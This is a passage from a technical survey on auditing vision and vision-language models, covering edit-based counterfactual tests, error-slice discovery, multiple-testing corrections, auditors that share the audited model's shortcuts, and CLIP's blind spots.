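Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) introduced the pixel check in *EDCT-Bench*, the work in which an editor replaced seagulls with pigeons. They developed it for *explanation-driven counterfactual testing*, which checks whether a vision-language model's explanations fit the picture. The audited model answers a question and explains its answer, for example by saying that the sport is rugby because the ball is oval. A language model picks up to two visual features from the explanation, and an editor changes them one after the other. The audited model then answers and explains again.

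To check an edit, a program outlines the object that should have changed, using the original picture if the edit alters or removes the object and the edited picture if the edit adds it. It counts a pixel as changed if its colour, edges or local structure differs by more than a set amount. Let *r*<sub>in</sub> be the share of changed pixels inside the outline and *r*<sub>out</sub> the share outside. The edit passes if

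$$r_{\text{in}} > 0.10 \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{out}} < 0.30$$

If an edit fails, the editor gets one more try, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. The program discards the rest.

These limits are loose. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, an edit can pass even though it changes only 1% of the picture inside the outline and more than 26% outside it. Ding and colleagues compared the check with two people's judgements of 128 edits. The check agreed with one person on 115 edits and with the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. This agreement is good, but it doesn't show that the check catches bad edits. If nearly all of the 128 edits were good, a program that accepted every edit would also agree with people about 90% of the time.

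Ding and colleagues ran the test on 300 pictures with questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. A language model judged whether the new answer fitted the edit and whether the new explanation avoided citing evidence that the edit had removed. The answer didn't always have to change, since a car without headlights is still recognisable from its tyres and windscreen. Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, passing both parts 60% of the time, and Gemma3-27B did worst, at 44%. For all six, the answer passed more often than the explanation. None of them is among the leading models of late 2026.

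In one case, the editor replaced the rugby ball with a football, and the model still answered that the sport was rugby, giving the ball's oval shape as its reason. The judge counted this as a failure, but it works from the editing instructions rather than the edited picture. If the editor had produced another oval ball, the pixel check could have passed the edit, and the judge would have marked a correct answer wrong.

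The choice of judge also affects the score. When GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B, which both extracted the features and judged the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by six to eight points. Changing the editor changed it by only about one point. Over five runs with the same settings, the score averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the three-point lead over the second-best model may be due to chance. On 100 tests that two people and the program could all score, the two people agreed on 88, and the program agreed with them on 83 of those.

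### How often people draw the right conclusion from a slice

A method that groups errors on real photographs avoids flaws introduced by image editing. But someone still has to describe what the photographs in a group have in common, and the model may do well on other photographs that fit the description. Johnson and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in the COCO photographs, without planting any failures, and collected slices for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot produced 20 slices each, and another 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

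*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called PlaneSpot. It uses the audited model's internal features, whereas Domino uses CLIP embeddings. PlaneSpot reduces these features to two numbers per picture and adds a third, the model's confidence in the right label multiplied by a weight. It then groups the pictures with a mixture model and ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group with 30 errors in 60 pictures scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and ranks above one with nine errors in ten pictures, which scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

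Fifteen computer science students, all with some training in machine learning, each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice they saw 20 pictures, wrote one sentence about where the model fails, and marked the pictures that matched their sentence. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the sentence. They went through the top 80 and kept the first ones that did match, up to 40, using written rules to decide. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the picture had to contain at least one person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. They required at least 15 matching pictures, which they found for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They then compared the model's accuracy on these pictures with its accuracy on the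 100 that best matched "a photo of" the object, and counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the first set was at least 20 points lower.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Pictures that fitted the sentence (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 18 of 51 (35%) | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 12.8 |
| Domino | 32 of 44 (73%) | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped compared with random errors, but PlaneSpot's lead over them could be due to chance. The gap between Domino and PlaneSpot narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, so an engineer who acted on all of them without checking would waste much of the effort.

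The students found Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the pictures. But the number of pictures a hypothesis fitted didn't predict whether it was correct (the correlation was 0.06). Among the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. The 85 hypotheses are too few to rule out a weak link, but probably enough to rule out a strong one.

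People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one where they all wrote that the model fails on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. This may be partly because a slice can contain more than one group, while the main study let people describe only one. In a pilot study that let people write freely, they often joined two groups with "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal.

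The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the test pictures. CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the pictures that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways. In one, they compared the matching pictures with the whole class. In the other, they also changed the ranking to favour pictures that matched the hypothesis better than they matched the object's plain name.

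| Correct hypotheses | Main analysis | Compared with whole class | Compared with whole class, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino comes first and random errors last in every version, so the order is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The new ranking found more pictures that matched the sentences, but those pictures were also harder for the model. In a trial with five hypotheses, the model was right on 30% of the matching pictures from the new ranking and 47% of those from the original.

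Small samples also add uncertainty. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, the accuracy measured on a sample of 15 pictures will typically be off by about 12 points.

### Why a slice looks worse than the group it came from

A slice can be coherent but misleading because the method chose its pictures partly because the model got them wrong. Suppose a model recognises 80% of giraffes, with or without a fence in the picture. The test set has 100 pictures of giraffes behind fences, and the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A method that favours errors puts 20 of these pictures in a slice, 15 that the model got wrong and five that it got right. The user sees 20 giraffes behind fences and an accuracy of 25%, and wrongly concludes that fences make the model less accurate.

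Plumb and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model is right about 90% of images of zebras with people, but a method returns only the 10% it gets wrong, so the model's accuracy on these images appears to be zero. Johnson and colleagues think this kind of selection explains why coherence and correctness were unrelated in their study.

Measuring accuracy on every picture that fits the sentence, or on a fair sample of them, avoids this. SemSlicer, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), is meant to find all the examples that meet a stated criterion, whether or not the audited model got them right. In the giraffe example, this would return all 100 pictures, and the measured accuracy would be 80%.

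### Testing thousands of slices

Some slices look bad by chance, and the more slices a method examines, the more of these it will find. HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, produced 3,666 candidate slices on the benchmark that accompanies *GH-ESD*. If the audited model were actually no worse on any of them, and an engineer tested each one at the usual 5% level, an average of about 183 (0.05 × 3,666) would still appear to be failures. Many of the slices share pictures, so the false findings would tend to cluster, but the expected number would be the same.

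For *m* independent tests at level α, *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false finding as

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

At the 5% level, this passes one half with only 14 tests.

The simplest protection is to search for slices in one set of photographs and test them in a separate set. Retesting the 183 false findings at the 5% level should leave only about nine. But dividing the photographs leaves fewer for each test, and a slice of ten, the smallest that HiBug2 accepts, becomes two slices of about five.

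The other protection is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 3,666 slices gives 0.0014%. For a model that normally gets 20% of pictures wrong, the effect is severe:

| Pictures in the slice | Errors needed for one test | Errors needed for 3,666 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 28 | 39 |

With this correction, a slice of ten pictures can almost never count as a failure, even if the model's true error rate on such pictures is 50%. *Context-Aware Testing* describes this as a trade-off between reporting false failures and missing real ones.

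The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It accepts some false findings but tries to keep their average share of the total below a chosen limit *q*. It ranks the *L* hypotheses by *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. It then finds the largest rank *r* for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and accepts the first *r* hypotheses. Here is an invented example with five hypotheses and a limit of 10%:

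| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.06 | yes |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.08 | no |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.10 | no |

Bonferroni at the same 10% would apply the limit of 0.02 to all five and accept only the first two.

Both corrections require knowing the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for an agent that keeps generating new hypotheses. Slice Finder, the tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), instead uses *alpha-investing*, which starts with a budget for false findings, spends some of it on each test, and earns some back whenever a test gives a significant result. An agent such as SAIA, which tests its own conclusions one after another, could in principle do the same.

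*SubROC* (2025) searches for groups in one part of the data and tests them in the other. The test compares each group's score with the scores of 1,000 random groups of the same size and mix of classes. Matching the mix matters because a group can score badly just by containing more of a difficult class. The method then corrects for the number of groups tested, using a stricter variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With only 1,000 random groups, it can't measure probabilities much below one in a thousand, so it works best when the search produces a short list of groups.

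### What these checks remove, and what they miss

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured what such checks do in practice. They audited a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but their method, JANUS, works with any list of yes-or-no properties, including image tags, as long as the list is fixed before anyone looks at the errors. For each property, JANUS subtracts the error rate on examples without it from the error rate on examples with it. To estimate how large a difference chance can produce, JANUS shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples and recalculates the difference. These shuffled properties are called *decoys*.

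If *R*(τ) of the *L* real properties and *D*(τ) of the *K* decoys show a difference of at least τ, JANUS estimates the share of false findings as

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}$$

Suppose that ten of 40 properties and five of 200 decoys reach the threshold. One decoy in 40 has passed, so about one of the 40 properties should pass by chance, and an estimated one in ten of the selected properties is a false finding. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then tests the selected properties on fresh examples, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten points.

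In one test on long documents, a property that seemed to lower the error rate by 36 points lowered it by only 5 on fresh examples. Its *p*-value was 0.008, which would have looked convincing on its own, but the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for all 34 candidates raised it to 0.28.

Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors themselves, so any reported pattern had to be false. On the same documents, this time with 41 properties, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg correction followed by the same fresh-data test. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to about 4%. The standard correction therefore seems the better choice when it is available.

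The checks also reject many real failures. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference in less than 10% of trials. To be confirmed in 80% of trials, the difference had to be about 36 points, or 46 when there were 41 properties to test. A 15-point gap would matter a great deal in a pedestrian detector. If an audit this small finds nothing, the engineer has learned very little about whether such a gap exists.

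GH-ESD starts with far fewer hypotheses, so correcting for their number loses less statistical power. When the researchers replaced its usual test with a rank correlation and applied this correction, the results stayed stable. Some hypotheses still lacked data. For example, the benchmark had too few cars behind trees to show whether trees were a problem.

### Looking for counter-examples

Fresh data and correction help to establish that errors are more common in a group, but they don't establish why. In this invented example, a detector looks for giraffes in 300 pictures:

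| Giraffes missed | Dark pictures | Bright pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fence | 30 of 60 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Without a fence | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

The detector misses nearly twice as large a share of giraffes behind fences as of other giraffes, and it would do so again in a new set of similar photographs. But the fences don't cause the difference, which arises because more of the pictures with fences are dark and the detector does worse on dark pictures.

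An engineer who searches only for more missed giraffes behind fences will keep finding them. AdaVision, the interactive testing tool, encourages this kind of search because it looks for pictures similar to earlier failures. This works well for finding failures but doesn't test an explanation well. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve pictures that contradict the user's hypothesis, which here would be giraffes behind fences that the detector found and giraffes in the open that it missed. Most of the giraffes it found behind fences are in bright pictures, and more than half of those it missed in the open are in dark ones, which would point the engineer to the lighting. Editing out the fences would be a more direct test, as long as the editing didn't also brighten the pictures.

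## When the auditor shares the audited model's shortcuts

Most auditors and audited models learned from images and captions on the web, and sometimes both contain the same network. LANCE, for instance, uses CLIP to filter its edited images even when it audits CLIP. An auditor that relies on the same shortcut as the audited model may miss real failures or report false ones.

### Where a shared shortcut can enter

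Suppose that the audited model and the auditor both associate dog sleds with snow. This could affect any of five steps in an audit:

| Step | What the auditor does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | A language model lists properties to test | It never suggests a dog sled on sand |
| Rendering | An editor or generator makes the picture | It adds snow that nobody asked for |
| Filtering | CLIP discards pictures that don't fit the class or caption | It discards good pictures of sleds on sand |
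| Matching | CLIP or a captioner decides which pictures fit a description | It doesn't count a sled on sand as a dog sled |
| Judging | A vision-language model decides whether an answer is right | It accepts "wheelbarrow" for a sled on sand |

In an invented example, a generator makes 100 good pictures of dog sleds on sand, and the audited model gets 40 of them wrong. If a filter wrongly discards 30 pictures at random, the model gets about 28 of the remaining 70 wrong, which is still 40%. But if the filter shares the model's shortcut, all 30 discarded pictures may be ones that the model got wrong. The model then gets only 10 of the remaining 70 wrong, so its error rate appears to be about 14%.

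Vendrow and colleagues ran this risk when they used CLIP to check generated pictures of plates. They chose the filter's threshold using ImageNet pictures, in which plates are seldom empty, so the filter could have rejected pictures of empty plates, which were the ones their classifier failed on. They still found this failure, so the filter can't have removed every empty plate.

False alarms are easier to deal with than omissions, because someone can test a false hypothesis by running the audited model on fresh photographs that people have labelled. Statistical corrections and counter-examples can also rule it out, but none of these checks can add a hypothesis that the auditor never proposed. In Classifier-to-Bias, for example, Llama failed to propose most of the known biases, so the method would have missed them even with perfect pictures and labels. Only a new search, by people or by different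 models, could find them.

### When a biased captioner does no harm

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPELUNKA* that an audit can give the right answer even if its captioner has its own biases. Their method looks for unexpected associations in CLIP and similar models, and needs no labels. BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, captions every picture in a set, such as photographs of people. Llama 3.1 picks out short phrases from each caption, such as "tie" or "white background", and a clustering program merges phrases with the same meaning into what the researchers call *entities*.

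The audited model then ranks all the pictures by how well they fit a query, such as "person". For each entity *e*, the program takes the share of captions that mention it among the top results and subtracts the share in the whole set:

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e) = p_{\text{obs}}^{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{obs}}^{\text{all}}(e)$$

The method repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the pictures and reports an entity if the 95% interval excludes zero. It was tested on AIMv2, a model similar to CLIP, using a set of face photographs called FairFace. Captions of AIMv2's top results for "person" mentioned an Asian woman 18.7 percentage points more often than captions in the whole set, and smiling 12.3 points more often. The researchers also planted an association by turning half of a set of television pictures grey. When they searched for "expensive", none of CLIP's top 20 pictures were grey, and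 the method ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest association.

The argument about captioner bias takes a few lines of algebra. Let α be the true-positive rate, which is the chance that the captioner mentions *e* when it is in the picture. Let β be the false-positive rate, the chance that it mentions *e* when it isn't there. If *e* is really in a share *p* of the pictures, the expected share of captions that mention it is

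$$\alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

Subtracting the value for the whole set from the value for the top results cancels the first β:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{obs}}] = (\alpha-\beta)\,(p^{\text{top}} - p^{\text{all}}) = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If α is 80%, β is 5%, and the true shares are 40% and 30%, *e* will appear in 35% and 27.5% of the captions. The observed shift is 7.5 points instead of 10, but it has the right sign. The sign will be right for any captioner that mentions *e* more often when it is present than when it is absent.

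By the same formula, the audit misses *e* if the captioner never mentions it. Both α and β are then zero, so the observed shift is zero however strongly the audited model favours *e*.

Parent and colleagues also prove a version for limited samples. With *k* top results out of *n* pictures, the sign is right with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$\lvert(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}\rvert > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\Big)\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

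For the top 100 of 2,000 pictures and a δ of 5%, the right-hand side of the bound is 15 points. Most of the shifts they report for faces are between 5 and 10 points, too small for a guarantee at that sample size. But the bound is conservative, and in practice they rely on the resampling.

### When the sign flips

The derivation uses the same α and β for the top results and the whole set, even though the audited model selected the top results rather than sampling them at random. For example, the top results for "TV" probably show large televisions, and a captioner may write less about the rest of the room when a television fills the picture.

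In this invented example, the captioner has no false positives but often leaves out lamps in the top results:

| | Top results | All pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that contain a lamp | 40% | 30% |
| Lamps that the captioner mentions | 60% | 90% |
| Captions that mention a lamp | 24% | 27% |

The audited model favours pictures with lamps by 10 points, but the captions show a 3-point shift in the opposite direction. With these shares, the captions show the wrong direction whenever the captioner's detection rate in the top results is below three-quarters of its overall rate, which is 67.5% here.

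A shared shortcut could produce unequal rates of this kind. Suppose the audited model ranks certain faces highly for "good person", and the captioner tends to describe the same faces as smiling whether or not they are. People smile in 30% of the top results and 30% of all pictures, and the captioner detects 90% of smiles in each set. But it also reports a smile in 20% of the top results without one, compared with 5% of all pictures without one. The captions will then mention smiling in 41% of the top results and 30.5% of all pictures, although the true rates are equal. People could expose this false alarm by labelling the smiles themselves.

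Parent and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that their results hold up, including broad agreement among three captioners (BLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL) on the direction of the shifts. But LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image network, so its agreement is weaker evidence when CLIP is the audited model.

They also repeated the face test on a second dataset, UTKFace, where 14 of 15 associations kept their sign, far more than expected by chance. Some became very small, though. For one CLIP model, the shift for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The same captioner probably described both datasets. If so, any mistake it makes on the pictures the audited model ranks highest would appear in both.

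Comparing the captions with real labels is a more direct check. In a set of jewellery photographs, the frequencies of rings, bracelets and so on in the captions were close to the true ones. However, the jewellery is the main subject of those pictures, and a captioner is more likely to miss something in the background.

Their headline score is circular because the classifier's inputs and the ranking it predicts both come from the same CLIP image vectors. They used CLIP to measure how similar each picture was to 16 discovered entities, and trained the classifier on those similarities to predict which pictures CLIP would rank in its top 5%. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.93, higher than for the four methods they compared it with. But a word that means nearly the same as the query would also predict the ranking very well, without revealing any shortcut. The score also doesn't depend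 on whether the captions were correct.

### Expectations about who wears an apron

Experiments with SAIA, the agent that tests its own conclusions, offer evidence about the proposing and rendering steps. Li and colleagues built 30 detectors with a stereotyped preference, such as one that scores aprons higher when a woman wears them, and another 30 with the preference reversed, so that aprons score higher on men. SAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of the reversed detectors less well. Further rounds of testing improved the descriptions of both kinds.

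The two groups contain the same objects, so the objects can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations limit the hypotheses it considers and make it confirm them too easily.

The image generator probably contributes too. When the prompt was "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues audited a tie detector that gives higher scores to ties worn by men, and replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found this bias every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. A generator with the same bias as the audited model can hide that bias, because if every picture shows a man, every score is high and the agent has no low scores to compare them with.

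The benchmark depends on similar models. SigLIP detects whether a bench is wooden or on a beach, and a classifier trained on FairFace predicts a person's age or gender. A model given a planted reliance on beaches therefore relies on whatever SigLIP classifies as a beach. If SigLIP can't detect a property, Li and colleagues can't plant a reliance on it this way, so the benchmark can't show whether SAIA would miss it.

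### What CLIP misses

CLIP often does the filtering and matching, so its gaps affect many auditors. One gap is in recognizing objects near the edge of a picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs of one object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. Each model chose the best of four descriptions, which named the object, the furniture, both, or something else. The right answer was always "both". When the object was on the furniture, it was usually near the middle of the picture.

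| Accuracy (%) | Object near the centre | Object off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 |
| SigLIP | 97.1 | 69.6 |

All 17 models did worse on off-centre objects, by 17.5 to 56 points. An object under a table may also be darker or harder to make out, so the researchers pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the middle or near the edge. Accuracy was again lower near the edge.

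They then broke down CLIP's image vectors into weighted words. "Dog" was among the main words when a dog sat on a table in the middle of the picture, but not when it was off to one side. The network's vectors for individual parts of the picture still contained information about the dog, but the network lost it when combining them into one vector for the whole image. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which may have given the models this bias.

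An auditor that groups errors by CLIP vectors may therefore miss a failure caused by a cyclist at the edge of the road. Chew and colleagues tried drawing red boxes around objects before giving the picture to CLIP. This raised accuracy on off-centre objects from 35% to 69% for one large model but lowered it from 32% to 22% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. An auditor would therefore have to test the fix on the CLIP model it uses.

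CLIP also does worse on pictures unlike those that people usually post online. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on photographs taken by people who are blind or have low vision. On average, accuracy was 15 points lower than on ordinary web photographs. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst. Poor lighting and partly hidden objects explained some of the gap.

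The models were also worse at recognising items that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. In photographs of a single object, they recognised 42% of these items and 59% of other items. In cluttered scenes, they recognised 26% and 51%. Captions in three large training sets mentioned the assistive items about 16 times less often than the other items, after adjusting for the number of names the researchers searched for. Larger training sets raised accuracy on both kinds of object but left the gap about the same.

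Massiceti and colleagues give examples of similar problems in three systems that use CLIP: a detector, a segmentation model and the image generator DALL-E 2. An auditor might use models like these to make or check a picture of a guide cane. If the audited model has trouble with guide canes because web captions rarely mention them, the auditor may have trouble for the same reason.

### Why a bigger auditor may not help

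An obvious remedy is a larger or more accurate auditor. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested this idea on 194 CLIP-style models by measuring their accuracy on ImageNet and on the worst-performing group in two datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender. In UrbanCars, the harder of the two, city and country cars appear with two misleading cues: the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

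The rank correlation between a model's size and its ImageNet accuracy was 0.68. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars. Someone who picked an auditor by ImageNet accuracy could easily end up with the one that scored 31.2%.

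The training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two sets of models probably also differ in type. When they compared otherwise similar models, those trained on larger and better-filtered datasets still did better.

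Larger models may pass on more of their biases when they retrieve pictures. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly three models associated pictures or phrases about social groups with pleasant or unpleasant content. They then checked what the models retrieved for the same items. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.83, and the correlation was higher in the larger models. Some correlation is inevitable, because both measures come from the same similarities. An auditor that uses a biased embedding to retrieve test pictures will probably get a biased sample.

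### Judges that overlook errors

The last step is to decide whether the audited model's answer is right. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions about small objects wrong and 10% of other questions. A judge that detects only a third of the mistakes about small objects, but all of the other mistakes, would report a 10% error rate for both kinds of question.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested four models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. All four were among the strongest available in April 2026. The researchers introduced errors into good answers and generated images, such as moving a book from under a table to on top of it. People checked more than 4,000 of these altered examples. When a judge scored one answer or image at a time, the researchers counted an error as missed if the score stayed the same. In some settings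 the judges missed more than half of the errors, often ones involving position or fine visual detail.

These figures may not apply directly to an auditor that only marks answers right or wrong, because the judges sometimes mentioned a small error in their explanations without lowering the score. They did better when they compared the good and altered versions side by side, but an auditor can do that only if it already has a correct answer.

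Some judges hardly use the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), access to the image improved the judges' results by less than 5%. The judges also tended to prefer the more informative answer, even when they could identify it as wrong. If the audited model gives a detailed answer based on what similar scenes usually contain, a judge like this may well accept it.

### Using disagreement to find the gaps

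An auditor can look for its own blind spots by comparing two models. MultiMon, from Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, does this for CLIP's text network. It searches large collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP treats as nearly the same but a second, text-only network treats as different. An example is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". For two sentences *a* and *b*, MultiMon looks for the highest values of

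$$\cos\big(E_{\text{CLIP}}(a),E_{\text{CLIP}}(b)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \cos\big(E_{\text{ref}}(a),E_{\text{ref}}(b)\big) < 0.7$$

where *E*<sub>ref</sub> is the second network, DistilRoBERTa. GPT-4 reads the top 150 pairs and describes the patterns, then writes new pairs to test each description. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation, quantity and position, and 12 of them succeeded at least half the time.

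Working from general knowledge, without the sentence pairs, the language models proposed only two of the 14 patterns. Most of the discoveries therefore came from the disagreement between the two networks.

These failures carry over to image generators. Tong and colleagues used four generators to make pictures from 100 of MultiMon's new pairs, and at least one picture was wrong for 80% of the pairs. The rate was about 20% for pairs based on random sentences. In an audit, a generator may draw many cups when the auditor asks for a few, and a CLIP filter may then accept the picture because it barely distinguishes the two captions.

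*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), on which Tong also worked, applies the idea to pictures. The second network is DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. One pair might show a dog facing left and a dog facing right. If the audited model fails only on dogs facing left, a method that relies on CLIP vectors has almost no information for separating or naming that group.

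The researchers used GPT-4 to identify nine types of difference from 150 such pairs, including direction, number and viewpoint. They then tested CLIP-style models and found that larger models and training sets helped with only two of the nine types, colour and an object's state or condition. Each type had only 15 test pairs, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement in the others.

They also found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's image network, tended to struggle with the same types as CLIP. The correlations were above 0.7, although each is based on only nine points. Using one of these models to check CLIP would give little protection against its mistakes.

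Comparing two networks can't reveal a difference that both of them miss. It also doesn't find the opposite error, where CLIP gives very different vectors to pictures that should be alike. Different networks can have the same gaps. Tong and colleagues gave 27 prompts that had exposed CLIP's failures to two generators with other text networks, and about 70% of the prompts failed there too. They had picked these prompts as good examples, so 70% is probably too high for MultiMon's prompts in general. They suspect that the shared gaps come from similarities in the networks' training data.

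### Checking a failure with people and several models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, combined a language model with human review and tests on several models. They wanted to collect questions that vision-language models get wrong because of a shortcut, such as assuming that it's raining because someone has an umbrella. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and narrowed them down in three stages:

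| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's wrong answers | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o blames a shortcut and names it | 1,717 |
| People agree, correcting the name if necessary | 194 |
| A test with generated pictures supports it | 124 |

In the last stage, they generated ten pictures with the suspected shortcut and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 points less accurate when the shortcut was present.

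The human review was essential because it removed nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's explanations. The picture test is weaker than it looks, because a 30-point gap is only three pictures out of ten. If a shortcut had no effect and each model was right half the time, one model would show a gap that large about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show it about 35% of the time. Requiring two of the three to agree would have been much stricter.

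These failures are common across models. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from several companies on the 124 original questions in the finished set, and all of them scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. Some of the 124 may be hard, but the low scores suggest that an auditor from a different company could easily have the same shortcut as the audited model. All 15 are older, so current models may do better.

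The set also has omissions that the later stages couldn't correct. It contains no shortcut that misleads other models but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o also rejected 9,508 of its own errors before anyone else looked at them. If shortcuts caused 2% of those, Yang and colleagues missed about 190, nearly as many as the 194 that people accepted. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected errors would give an estimate of how many were missed.

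## Failures that are never put into words

An auditor that doesn't share the audited model's shortcuts can still miss a failure if nothing in the audit describes it. A property may go undescribed for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some properties are easy to name, but nobody proposes them. LANCE, for example, makes five kinds of edit, none of which changes the camera angle, so it would test a dog sled seen from above only by chance. Prabhu and colleagues point out that such factors are easy to add.

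Other properties need a specialist to name them. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) grouped chest X-rays on which a pneumonia classifier did badly. In some groups they noticed a letter R at the side of the picture or very high contrast. They had no expertise in radiology and couldn't tell what the remaining groups had in common. A radiologist might have recognised a pattern, but the groups may also have been meaningless.

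A property can also be easy to see but hard to describe. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated random squiggles for their experiments in *VLMs Need Words*. Anyone can see that two squiggles differ, but few people could describe one well enough for someone else to pick it out. Many textures and arrangements of objects are like this.

Finally, people can't see some properties. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that JPEG compression and camera model affect how similarly an image network represents two pictures. The pictures in a group of errors might therefore come from the same camera, but a captioner would describe their visible content instead. Such properties are often easy to name once someone checks the file metadata. LADDER used metadata to find that a file setting affected a mammogram classifier.

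### What captions leave out

People write captions to tell someone about a picture, so they mention what stands out and skip what the reader would assume. They might write "a green banana" but rarely "a yellow banana". *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) defines *reporting bias* as the gap between what is in a picture and what people mention, and notes that people often notice typical properties without mentioning them. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) roughly measured this gap in 500 densely labelled photographs. The average picture contained 8.04 main objects, and the average caption mentioned only 2.7 of them.

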